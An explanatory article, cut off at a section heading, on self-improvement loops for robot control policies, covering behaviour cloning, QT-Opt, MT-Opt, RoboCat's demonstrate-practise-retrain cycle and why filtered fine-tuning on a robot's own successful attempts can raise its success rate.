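# Self-improvement loops for robots: adapting to new tasks, collecting experience and retraining a generalist policy

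## How generalist robot policies are trained

A self-improvement loop for robots is a training procedure in which robots practise tasks and their developers use the recordings to train the next version of the control software. The loop starts from a generalist policy, a single model that can do many tasks. In each round, developers adapt the policy to a new task with a few human demonstrations, let the adapted copy attempt the task many times, and then train a new generalist on the old and new recordings together. Google DeepMind ran such a loop with RoboCat in 2023. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a related procedure to improve one policy across a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The main risks are that errors compound and that the training data drift from round to round. Nearly all the evidence comes from manipulation, in which robots grasp and move objects.

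### From camera images to motor commands

Suppose a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. The robot used in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) at the company Physical Intelligence, for example, has two arms with six joints each, a two-fingered gripper on each arm, one camera between the arms and one on each wrist. Fifty times a second, it needs a target position for every joint and a command for each gripper, 14 numbers in all. The policy is the model that supplies these numbers. It takes in the camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and the instruction "put the apple in the bowl", and it outputs the next actions. Nobody programs in the location of the apple or the path of the arm.

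Large models are too slow to compute each of these commands separately, so current policies predict a short run of future actions at once, called an action chunk. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 actions as a typical length, or one second of motion at 50 commands a second. One chunk might move the gripper to the apple, and the next might close the gripper around it. The policy receives new images between chunks, and many robots carry out only the first part of a chunk before the policy predicts another.

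A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy. It counts as a success if the apple is in the bowl before time runs out, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Throughput is the number of successes per hour. A policy with a higher success rate can have lower throughput. For example, a policy that succeeds nine times in ten but takes two minutes per attempt completes 27 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds eight times in ten and takes one minute per attempt completes 48. Amin and colleagues report both measures, with human raters deciding which attempts succeeded.

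### Generalists and vision-language-action models

A generalist policy can do many tasks, often on several kinds of robot, and an instruction specifies which one to do. A specialist is a policy adapted to one task, usually by further training of a generalist. Most current generalists are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web what apples and bowls look like, and training it further to output robot actions. Sa and colleagues note that vision-language models recognise objects but cannot predict contact forces or how a material will deform, so that knowledge has to come from robot data.

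*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model of the same name with about five billion parameters. About four billion belong to the vision-language model. Another 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that takes the larger one's internal activity as input and generates the chunk of actions. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them, over several steps, towards a chunk that a demonstrator might have produced. Flow matching helps when there is more than one good way to act. If half the operators steer left around a mug and half steer right, a network that outputs the average of their movements will hit the mug, whereas flow matching can generate a path on one side.

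Models other than VLAs can now control a robot arm. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 evaluations in which two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, issued low-level robot commands directly, although they were still weaker at manipulation than at other skills.

### Copying people, and what fine-tuning changes

A demonstration is a recorded performance of a task, usually by a person who steers the robot remotely. The operator may hold virtual-reality controllers, or move a pair of "leader" arms that the robot's own arms follow. The recording pairs what the robot observed at each moment with the command it received. Behaviour cloning is supervised training on these pairs, and its objective fits on one line:

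$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $D$ is the set of recordings, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded chunk of $H$ actions. Training adjusts the parameters until the recorded actions become as probable as possible. (Flow matching optimises an approximation of this quantity.)

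The formula does not include whether the apple reached the bowl, and the policy copies bad habits along with good ones. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained policies on successful demonstrations that contained unnecessary detours. The policies kept about 90% of the extra path length, and when 80% of the data contained detours, execution slowed by 29%. Behaviour cloning also suffers from compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the robot into situations unlike its training data, where it makes further mistakes.

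Developers usually apply behaviour cloning in two stages. They first pretrain the policy on a large and varied collection of robot data, often mixed with web data. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task, so it only has to adjust skills it already has. Fine-tuning can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on older tasks.

How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs depends heavily on the generalist policy. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. On the ten-task suite that varies the layout of objects, five of the six models succeeded 97–99% of the time after training on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, about five per task, their success rates ranged from 31% to 94%. π0.5 did better with 25 demonstrations (75%) than its predecessor π0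 did with 50 (63%), although the two share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining.

The same experiments varied which parameters fine-tuning could change. When Chand and Villa Floran froze the vision-language part and updated only the action-generating part, π0.5's score on long tasks fell from 98% to 47%. Scores for recent versions of GR00T, a family of VLAs from Nvidia, changed by at most six points. This may be because Nvidia kept the vision-language part largely frozen during GR00T's pretraining, but the two families differ in many other ways. All these figures come from simulation.

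In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained policies fail outright on many new tasks. A single demonstration got them to attempt the right thing but not to succeed reliably, and some of the resulting policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. To become reliable, such policies need either practice or many more human demonstrations.

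### Why robot data are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robotics has no comparable store of recorded physical interaction, as *TeleDex* (2026) points out, so somebody has to produce each demonstration in real time on a real machine. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each demonstration collected by remote control took about 48 seconds, including resetting the scene, and 150 demonstrations took about two hours. Operator time grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

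Steering a robot by remote control is also slower than using one's own hands. *RoboPaint* (2026) compared the two with trained operators and found that picking up and placing an object took about 2.6 times as long with the robot. The ratio reached 5.3 in the harder tasks, which included clearing a table and folding clothes.

Between attempts, a person or machine also has to reset a real scene, for example by taking the apple out of the bowl and putting it back on the table, whereas a program can restore a simulated scene instantly. Dong and colleagues add that if a reset fails unnoticed, the next attempt begins from the wrong state and may enter the training data under the wrong label. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts setup, calibration and rejected recordings among the burdens of collecting data.

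Companies have nevertheless collected a lot of training data. The Maniformer team, which works with the robot maker AgiBot, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data covering more than 20,000 tasks. That averages roughly ten hours per task, and the data may not cover a customer's new task.

### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own actions. After each step the robot receives a numerical reward, and training aims to maximise the total. The reward can be very simple. Wang and colleagues give 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Amin and colleagues subtract 1 for every step until the task is done and a large constant if the attempt fails, which favours fast successes. Almost every method for learning from practice uses three quantities derived from the rewards.

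The return is the total reward over an attempt $\tau$ that ends at step $T$:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

The value is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect from the present moment onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(o_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\Big]$$

The advantage is how much better an action turns out than what the policy would do on average in that state. One way to estimate it is to look $N$ steps ahead, add the rewards collected on the way to the value of the state the robot has reached, and subtract the value of the state it started from:

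$$A^{\pi}(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V^{\pi}(o_{t+N})\Big]-V^{\pi}(o_t)$$

Suppose the reward is −1 for each step, and the policy needs 200 more steps on average to get the apple into the bowl. Leaving failures aside, the value is −200. If the robot spends 50 steps getting a firm grip and then needs only 120 more, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200, or +30, so the action saved 30 steps. If the gripper instead knocks the apple away during those 50 steps and 190 steps remain, the advantage is −40.

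Nobody knows these values exactly, so a neural network called the value function estimates them from recorded attempts. A critic is a value function that scores a particular action in a particular state, so training can compare several possible movements before the robot makes any of them.

### Early history: QT-Opt and MT-Opt

Robots were practising on a large scale well before VLAs existed. QT-Opt, built at Google by Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), learned only to pick objects out of a bin. Earlier robot systems had also taught themselves to grasp, but they had not used reinforcement learning to plan over a whole sequence of movements. Seven robot arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. The reward was 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for each step. To check a grasp, the robot dropped the object and software compared camera images.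 People swapped the objects every four hours during business hours and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends.

QT-Opt chose movements with a critic instead of a separate policy network. The critic took a camera image and a possible gripper movement and estimated how well the attempt would end. The system scored 64 random candidates, drew a second batch resembling the best six, and picked from those. Random movements would almost never have lifted anything, so a crude hand-written program with a success rate of 15–30% collected the first data. The learned policy took over data collection once its success rate reached 50%.

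Training on the 580,000 stored grasps gave 87% success on objects the robots had never handled. The robots then collected another 28,000 grasps with the current policy while training continued, which raised success to 96% with only about 5% more data. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that fresh attempts expose the movements that the critic overrates. The policy also developed behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip.

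In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to 12 tasks, including lifting a named object and placing food on a particular part of a plate. They collected nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months, again with about seven robots, and automated two chores that would otherwise have needed a person at each machine. A motorised bin tipped its contents back to the start, cutting each attempt to about 25 seconds, including the reset. A success detector, a learned model that predicts from images whether a task has been completed, assigned the rewards. People still had to label about 5,000 images per task to train it.

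The detectors also let one attempt count towards several tasks. If a robot tried to lift any object and lifted a carrot, the attempt counted as a success for "lift the carrot" and a failure for "lift the sausage". Using failures from other tasks helped. A policy for lifting the sausage succeeded 3% of the time when it trained on the available successes and only that task's own failures, while MT-Opt succeeded 39% of the time with the same successes plus failures from other tasks.

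MT-Opt's success rate still varied widely across the 12 tasks, averaging 58%. It was 89% for lifting arbitrary objects, a task for which the system had 635,000 attempts, but only 29% for lifting a toy box, for which it had about 6,000.

Both systems learned short tasks largely from scratch, as Wang and colleagues observe, with no pretrained generalist policy to start from. MT-Opt identified each task by a code number, so each new task needed a new code, a new success detector and thousands more attempts. Experience from earlier tasks appeared to help. After 11,000 attempts at picking up a cloth, the version that could draw on that experience succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a version trained only on the new tasks.

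## The loop as RoboCat first ran it

RoboCat, which Google DeepMind presented in June 2023, started each new task from a pretrained generalist and a few hundred human demonstrations. Its developers then let the robots practise and trained the next generalist on the results. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, report that none of the earlier systems they surveyed could do this. The company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), lists five steps for each new task:

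1. People collect 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by remote control.
2. Developers fine-tune a copy of the generalist on them, which produces a specialist.
3. The specialist practises the task, about 10,000 times on average.
4. Developers add the demonstrations and the practice attempts to the existing training data.
5. They train a new generalist on the enlarged dataset.

The experiments covered 253 task variations, a little under half of them in simulation, and used 36 real arms of three types. Each arm worked above a basket 25 centimetres square. The robots stacked oddly shaped blocks, lifted fruit and vegetables, and fitted gears onto pegs.

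### A picture of the finished task

RoboCat's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,g)$, takes a goal image $g$, whereas most current policies take a written instruction. The image is a photograph of the finished task. For "put the apple in the bowl", $g$ might show a basket with an apple in a bowl. The photograph is only an example of success, so the bowl can be somewhere else as long as the apple ends up in it. Because the goal is a photograph, the method suits only tasks whose success is visible in the final state, which rules out a task like stirring a pot for a minute.

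The policy is a 1.18-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its design follows Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that played Atari games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm. Transformers process sequences of discrete tokens, so a separate network called a tokeniser converts each camera image into an eight-by-eight grid of tokens. Joint positions and motor commands also become tokens. Because the sequences can vary in length, one model can control both a Sawyer arm, which needs five numbers per step, and a Panda arm, which needs seven. The model's input holds about three time steps, or at most a third of a second of history.

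The model is trained by behaviour cloning to predict the recorded action, and it also has to predict the image tokens five steps into the future. In tests with smaller models, predicting five steps ahead raised success on unfamiliar stacking tasks by half compared with predicting tokens of the current image.

The loop started from a generalist that could do little except build with blocks. Bousmalis and colleagues ran many of their tests on one such model, RoboCat-lim. Nearly all its data came from simulated arms that had learned to stack blocks by reinforcement learning. Its only real-world data showed robots putting a red block on a blue one.

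### Adapting to a new task

Operators demonstrated each new task with a 3D mouse, and the team fine-tuned the generalist on the successful demonstrations. Because no measurement on recorded data reliably predicts how well a policy will do on a real robot, the team tested a saved copy of the policy after every 5,000 training steps, with 25 attempts each, and gave the best copy a final test of 100 attempts. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50,000 steps, so choosing the best copy could take 250 attempts on the robot.

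The best-known result came from stacking a blue block on a green one. Before fine-tuning, RoboCat-lim never succeeded at this on the real robot. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 82% of the time with 100 demonstrations and 88% with 500. Gato, which had not previously trained on these objects, had reached 60% with the same 500 demonstrations and some extra simulated data. Human operators succeeded in 74% of their attempts with this arm. The policy may have done better than they did because it copied only their successes.

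The final RoboCat generalist then adapted to 13 more tasks on real robots. One used a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which needs 14 numbers per step, twice as many as any robot in the training data.

| New task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a bowl | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Take fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% | 89% |
| Lift a gear with the three-fingered hand | 56% | 86% | 88% |
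| Take a wooden shape out of its hole | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Put a wooden shape into its hole | 6% | 13% | 84% |

The last task comes from a toddler's shape-sorting toy. The robot has to choose the right hole and turn the piece to fit, while the board can slide. Doubling the number of demonstrations doubled the success rate, but the policy still failed in almost seven out of eight attempts. A specialist this weak would produce few successes to learn from if it practised.

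For comparison, Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned 59 combinations of vision models and pretraining methods, none trained on robot data, and tested the best two on real robots. With 1,000 demonstrations, both did very poorly at the fruit-and-bowl tasks and at lifting the gear. This suggests that RoboCat's earlier robot data helped it adapt. In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, Eric Jang (2023), who worked on similar systems at the robot company 1X, was surprised that the team had not also trained a network from scratch on the same 1,000 demonstrations. He suspected that such a network might match the worst of the pretrained vision models.

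### Practice with a frozen specialist

Each specialist practised with its parameters frozen, so it did not learn during the attempts. People started and stopped the data collection. For each attempt, the specialist received the final image of a human demonstration as its goal.

The system also had to judge each attempt, so the team trained a separate success detector for every task on recordings that crowd workers had marked. Workers marked only the moments when the task changed from unsolved to solved or back, and software labelled the frames in between. A recording of 1,200 time steps usually needed fewer than five marks, and often just one.

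The detectors were right about 90% of the time, but when successes are rare, even that accuracy can let many failures be labelled as successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the detector misjudges one success in ten and one failure in ten. In 100 attempts, the detector will correctly accept nine successes and wrongly accept nine failures, so half of the attempts it labels as successes will be failures. Bousmalis and colleagues counted the successes in their final results by eye instead of relying on the detectors.

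To avoid resetting the scene by hand, the team grouped tasks into policy pools, in which one task undoes another. If a gear is on its peg, the robot practises removing it, and if the gear is lying in the basket, the robot practises putting it on. Three gears with three tasks each (lift, insert and remove) make a pool of nine tasks. Before each attempt, the success detectors determine which tasks are possible, and the software picks one at random. This makes every reset a practice attempt or a test as well. Larger pools also vary the positions in which objects start each task.

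Lifting tasks are simpler. A robot can try to lift a carrot from almost any arrangement of vegetables, so the software can run these tasks in any order without checking the scene. A hand-written program, rather than a pool, handled the coloured blocks, finding each one by its colour and moving it to a new place. Three of the 11 tasks RoboCat practised used these blocks, and the other eight were lifting tasks.

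The appendix of *RoboCat* lists the number of practice attempts for each task. They add up to 112,295, of which 37,467, about a third, succeeded. Apple lifting succeeded in 8,117 of 14,175 attempts, while strawberry lifting succeeded in only 195 of 2,366. If every attempt had run for its full time limit, the practice would have taken about 1,260 hours of robot time, not counting resets. People recorded more than 4,000 hours of demonstrations across all of RoboCat's tasks.

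### Learning from failures with hindsight goals

Two thirds of the practice attempts failed, and behaviour cloning copies whatever the recordings contain. RoboCat's developers therefore used the last image of each recording as its goal image, called a hindsight goal, and trained on the recording as if the robot had meant to produce that scene. If a robot tries to lift an apple but only pushes it into a corner of the basket, the recording is a bad demonstration of lifting, but it still shows how to get an apple into that corner.

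In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. It would have scored if the net had been further right, so the player can still learn from it. Their method stores each attempt once with its original goal and again with a goal it did reach, and calculates the reward for both. They first tried it on a puzzle in which a program flips one bit at a time to turn one string of bits into another, and gets a better reward only when the whole string matches. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with hindsight goals.

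Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped the reward and used imitation alone. Their policy attempts a goal, the algorithm replaces that goal with whatever the policy reached, and the policy trains on the relabelled recording before trying again. Bousmalis and colleagues describe RoboCat's self-improvement step as similar. Ghosh and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how well the new policy reaches its goals:

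$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)-4T(T-1)\alpha^{2}+C$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ finishes at its goal. $J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$ is the behaviour-cloning objective on the relabelled recordings, which training increases. $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and $C$ is a constant.

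The bound loosens quickly as the new policy diverges from the old one. RoboCat's fruit-lifting attempts last 300 steps, and with $T=300$ and $\alpha=0.01$ the middle term is already about 36, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect improvement, but not an estimate of its size. It also depends only on where an attempt ends, so a slow and roundabout attempt counts as a perfect demonstration.

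For successful attempts, RoboCat was also trained with goal images from other successes at the same task. A hindsight goal matches the end of its own recording exactly, including the position of every object in the basket. During practice, the goal image comes from a different occasion, when the other objects lay elsewhere. Training with images from other successes presumably teaches the policy to ignore such differences. By default, the developers used each type of goal half of the time for successes and only hindsight goals for failures. They needed the success detectors to choose goal images from other attempts, because an image from a failed attempt would show the wrong outcome.

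Relabelling loses some of the information in a failure. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) point out that a relabelled failure counts as a success at something else, so the policy never learns that its actions were wrong for the original goal. A policy that starts with a bad habit can then reinforce it by imitating itself. Zhang and colleagues added a second training signal that lowers the predicted chance of success for actions that ended far from the intended goal. In their experiments, this matched or beat the leading relabelling methods.

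RoboCat has no such signal, although starting from human demonstrations probably protects it from the worst early behavior. MT-Opt used failures as negative examples, because its critic learned from rewards. None of RoboCat's published comparisons leaves out the failures, so it is unclear how much they helped. When Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned on small sets of demonstrations, they got the best results from successes alone.

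### The next dataset and the next generalist

After practice, the developers combine everything into one dataset:

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}(H_i\cup P_i)$$

$D_k$ is the training data of round $k$, and $n$ is the number of new tasks. For the $i$-th new task, $H_i$ contains the human demonstrations and $P_i$ contains the relabelled practice attempts. The rule only adds recordings. The developers then train a new tokeniser and a new generalist. The specialists influence the new model only through the recordings they made.

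The final dataset contained about 3.8 million simulated attempts and 260,000 real ones. Practice supplied 43% of the real attempts but less than 3% of the total. These shares do not show how much each source influenced training, because the developers sampled some recordings more often than others. By default, they sampled every task variation equally often, regardless of how many recordings it had, and drew equally from its successes and failures. For one block-building task, practice produced ten times as many failures as successes, so sampling in proportion would have meant training mostly on failures for that task. Halfway through training the final generalist, they halved the weight of all simulated data to concentrate on real robots.

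### Testing the value of practice data

Bousmalis and colleagues ran one controlled test of the practice data's value. They trained two smaller models, with 364 million parameters each, on the block-building data and 500 demonstrations from four new tasks: lifting an apple, a banana and a peach, and stacking blue on green. One model also trained on the practice attempts, and it did better on all four tasks. Letting a specialist practise first was therefore more useful than only adding the demonstrations to the generalist's training data.

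Chance may account for part of the difference in this test, because the team trained each model only once. Repeating the training and robot testing would have taken too many resources. The specialists had trained on either 500 or 1,000 demonstrations, so their attempts may have passed on skills from demonstrations that the comparison model never received. If the specialists were as large as RoboCat-lim, which had 1.18 billion parameters, the smaller model may also have benefited from imitating a larger one. The test did not measure how many extra human demonstrations would have produced the same gain.

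The larger test compared the final generalist with the specialists that had produced its practice data. On most tasks, the generalist did about as well or better. Readers can use the appendix to roughly compare the success rate in the practice data with the final generalist's on each task.

| Task | Practice attempts | Success in practice | Final generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a potato | 9,870 | 28% | 67% |
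| Lift a peach | 13,534 | 18% | 57% |
| Lift a pepper | 9,339 | 24% | 49% |
| Lift a banana | 10,908 | 42% | 59% |
| Lift a carrot | 9,633 | 33% | 50% |
| Lift a cucumber | 9,728 | 42% | 50% |
| Build an inverted pyramid | 12,236 | 9% | 17% |
| Stack blue on green | 8,012 | 52% | 45% |
| Build a tower | 12,494 | 38% | 23% |
| Lift an apple | 14,175 | 57% | 40% |

(The eleventh task has no clear match, because the appendix lists a strawberry in the practice data and a lemon in the results.)

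The generalist did better on seven of these ten tasks and worse on three. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since a 50% success rate measured over 100 attempts has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The two columns were also scored differently, with people counting the generalist's successes and automatic methods labelling the practice attempts. Some of those practice attempts probably came from weaker versions of the specialists, because the team collected the data while testing successive versions.

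Besides practice, the generalist also had the advantage of training on every demonstration that people had collected by then, including 2,819 successful ones for lifting a carrot. The specialists had trained on only 500 or 1,000 per task. The test shows that one model can take over the skills of many specialists and often improve on them, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

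On some tasks, a specialist still did much better than the final generalist. RoboCat-lim reached 88% at stacking blue on green after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations. The generalist reached only 45%, even though it had the practice data as well as the demonstrations.

The final generalist was also more reliable on tasks for which people had supplied all the data. On the Panda arm, it lifted gears 94% of the time and fruit 54% of the time, although human operators succeeded at both tasks in about 95% of attempts. It had about 8,000 successful real demonstrations and over 120,000 simulated ones for each size of gear, all by people. It had about 2,100 successful demonstrations for each fruit, plus an average of roughly 10,000 practice attempts. Gears and fruit differ in shape, and the robot had four times as long to lift a gear, so the gap does not directly measure the value of human data.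 Still, roughly 10,000 practice attempts per fruit were not enough to make the simple task of lifting it reliable.

### The publicised doubling

RoboCat's best-known figures come from Google DeepMind's announcement, which reported that the initial version succeeded 36% of the time on previously unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations per task, and the final version 74% of the time. The company calls this a "virtuous cycle", in which learning more tasks makes the next ones easier to learn. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's RoboCat improves itself* repeated the claim that the success rate had doubled.

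This figure appears to come from two tasks, putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out. After 500 demonstrations, RoboCat succeeded at them 84% and 64% of the time, an average of 74%, and Bousmalis and colleagues compare RoboCat-lim with the final model on the same two tasks. The comparison therefore covers a narrow set of skills, close to the fruit lifting that the final model had already learned.

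The two models differed in much more than their practice data. The final model had also trained on additional simulated block-building tasks, thousands of human demonstrations of lifting fruit and vegetables, and about 780,000 human attempts at tasks with gears. Its tokeniser had trained on images of fruit, which RoboCat-lim's had not. Its peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, was 20 times higher. Any of these differences could have contributed to the rise from 36% to 74%.

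Google DeepMind credits the improvement to RoboCat's "growing breadth of experience", which includes the human and simulated data. Isolating the effect of practice would have required training a second full-size generalist on everything except the self-generated attempts. The controlled test made this comparison only on a small scale, and it measured success on the four tasks the robots had practised. It did not test whether a generalist trained on practice data learns further tasks more easily, so there is no direct evidence for the virtuous cycle.

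### One round in one laboratory

Bousmalis and colleagues ran a single round of the loop, as they state in the caption to their diagram, and they call the method a "basic building block" for autonomous improvement. They did not run another round, which would have meant fine-tuning the final generalist on new tasks, letting it practise and training a new generalist on the results. Their data therefore cannot show whether a second round would bring a similar gain, a smaller one or a loss.

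Jang read the work mainly as a study of transfer, or how much training on some tasks and robots helps with others, and did not discuss the self-improvement experiments. Jang thought that "none of the ideas are really new", but that the field needed this kind of careful testing on many tasks and several real robots. Jang also thought that better remote-control equipment might help more than better algorithms. Human operators built a tower in only half their attempts, and Jang guessed that cutting the demonstrations from 60 seconds to 30 would improve success more than almost any algorithmic change.

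Jang doubted that another laboratory would get the same numbers, even if it changed nothing except the size of the basket. Such details mattered in one of RoboCat's own experiments, where a 364-million-parameter model put gears on pegs in 38% of attempts when the base holding the pegs could slide, and in 64% when the team fixed it in place. Turning the fixed base around lowered the rate to 40%. Some results also changed between versions of the paper. The success rate for taking wooden shapes out of their holes after 1,000 demonstrations is 99% in the first version of *RoboCat* and 82% in the later one.

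## Why a policy can learn from its own attempts

RoboCat's final model trained partly on recordings that earlier versions of it had made. At first sight, this should not help. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in its data, so a policy that trains on its own actions should end up where it started. The objection has three premises:

1. The policy chose every action in the practice recordings.
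2. Training makes the next policy reproduce the recorded actions.
3. Nothing outside the policy affects which recordings it trains on, or how training uses them.

If all this were true, the next policy could at best be a copy of the last one. Suppose a policy grips a mug by the rim in 60% of its attempts and by the handle in 40%. Its recordings will show roughly the same split, and so will a policy trained to copy them all. Because any batch of recordings is finite, the copy will also pick up some random error.

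A robot policy can learn from its own attempts because something outside the policy affects its training. The policy chooses the actions, but the physical world determines what they lead to, and training can use the result.

### Where the new information comes from

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state the objection mathematically for any model that trains on its own output. Let $X$ stand for the facts that determine which outputs are right, and $Z_t$ for the model after round $t$. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much the model reveals about those facts. If nothing from outside enters the loop, then

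$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

because processing data cannot add information about their source. Randomness in the model's output does not change this, since random numbers are unrelated to the task. An outside signal $S$, such as a test result, raises the limit:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal provides and the model does not already contain. This is only an upper limit, so an outside signal makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it.

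For a robot, the most important outside signal is the physical outcome of each attempt. When the gripper closes on the rim of a mug, friction, weight and the mug's exact position determine whether the mug slips. Game-playing programs that train against themselves also benefit from an outside signal. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that these programs generate their own moves, but the rules determine who wins.

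The training method has to use the recorded outcome of each attempt, because plain behaviour cloning copies the actions that dropped a mug as readily as those that lifted it. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, compared three ways of learning from practice on six simulated tasks. Policies that copied all their attempts did worst on every task. The other two methods, copying only the successes and training a critic, both use the outcome.

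Success labels also add information. RoboCat's success detectors learned from images that crowd workers had marked, so their labels reflect human knowledge of what a finished task looks like. Each label carries at most one bit, so the labels for all 112,295 of RoboCat's practice attempts would fit into about 14 kilobytes.

The judge also has to stay independent of the model it judges. Li and colleagues trained a language model to check whether replies met certain requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them after each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. A robot's success detector could drift in the same way if its developers retrained it on its own labels without checking them.

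A policy can also learn from new starting states. Human demonstrations begin from arrangements that the operators set up, whereas practice, as in RoboCat's policy pools, leaves objects in places that nobody chose. The next attempt provides evidence about which action works from the new position, which the position alone does not show.

Finally, an operator can take over as the mug starts to slip, and may record a movement that the policy would never have produced. Corrections and new demonstrations therefore add new actions to the training data, while outcomes and success labels can only help training choose among actions that the policy already takes.

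### A worked example with two strategies

Suppose gripping the mug by the rim (strategy A) succeeds 30% of the time and gripping it by the handle (strategy B) succeeds 80% of the time. The policy starts by choosing A in 60% of attempts and B in 40%. In 100 attempts, it will succeed about 18 times with A and 32 times with B, for an overall success rate of 50%.

Filtered fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on only those attempts that were successful. B accounts for 32 of the 50 successes, so a policy that copies them exactly will choose B 64% of the time. Its overall success rate rises to 62%, although neither grip has become more reliable. If each round trains only on the latest successes, the improvement continues:

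| Rounds of training | Share of attempts using B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 83% | 71% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 4 | 97% | 79% |

The rule behind the table is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)=\frac{\pi_k(a)\,Q(a)}{V_k}$$

where $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability of choosing strategy $a$ after $k$ rounds, $Q(a)$ is that strategy's success rate and $V_k$ is the overall success rate. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing B over A by 80/30, or about 2.7. Keeping the older successes in the training data slows the change. With equal numbers of attempts per round, overall success after two rounds would be 67% instead of 71%.

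The ceiling is B's success rate, 80%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this result that also covers tasks with many steps. Repeating the update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. The proof assumes exact copying and exact success rates, which real training only approximates.

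The policy therefore doesn't learn a strategy that it never tries. Suppose strategy C, putting a finger inside the mug, would succeed 95% of the time. If its probability starts at zero, it stays at zero, because the rule only multiplies it by 0.95 each round. Even if the policy started by choosing C in 1% of attempts, C would need 22 rounds to become more common than B. There is also a 60% chance that a batch of 50 attempts would not include C, and a policy that copied that batch exactly would never choose C again.

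Real policies are less rigid than this, because neural networks generalise and their actions vary. Developers can also add variation on purpose. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues added a little smoothly changing noise to the robot's actions during practice, which improved average performance at every amount of data they tried. Small variations may refine a grip but are unlikely to turn a rim grip into a handle grip. A human demonstration can introduce the handle grip directly.

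The example also shows why some labelling errors do more damage than others. If a detector misjudges one attempt in ten at random, the first round still raises success from 50% to about 60%. But if it also accepts 90% of the failed rim grips, perhaps because a tipped mug looks like a lifted one, it will accept A more often than B, and overall success will fall to 48% after one round and towards 30% after many. Li and colleagues say more generally that random errors tend to cancel out during training, while systematic ones accumulate.

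### Filtered fine-tuning as weak reinforcement learning

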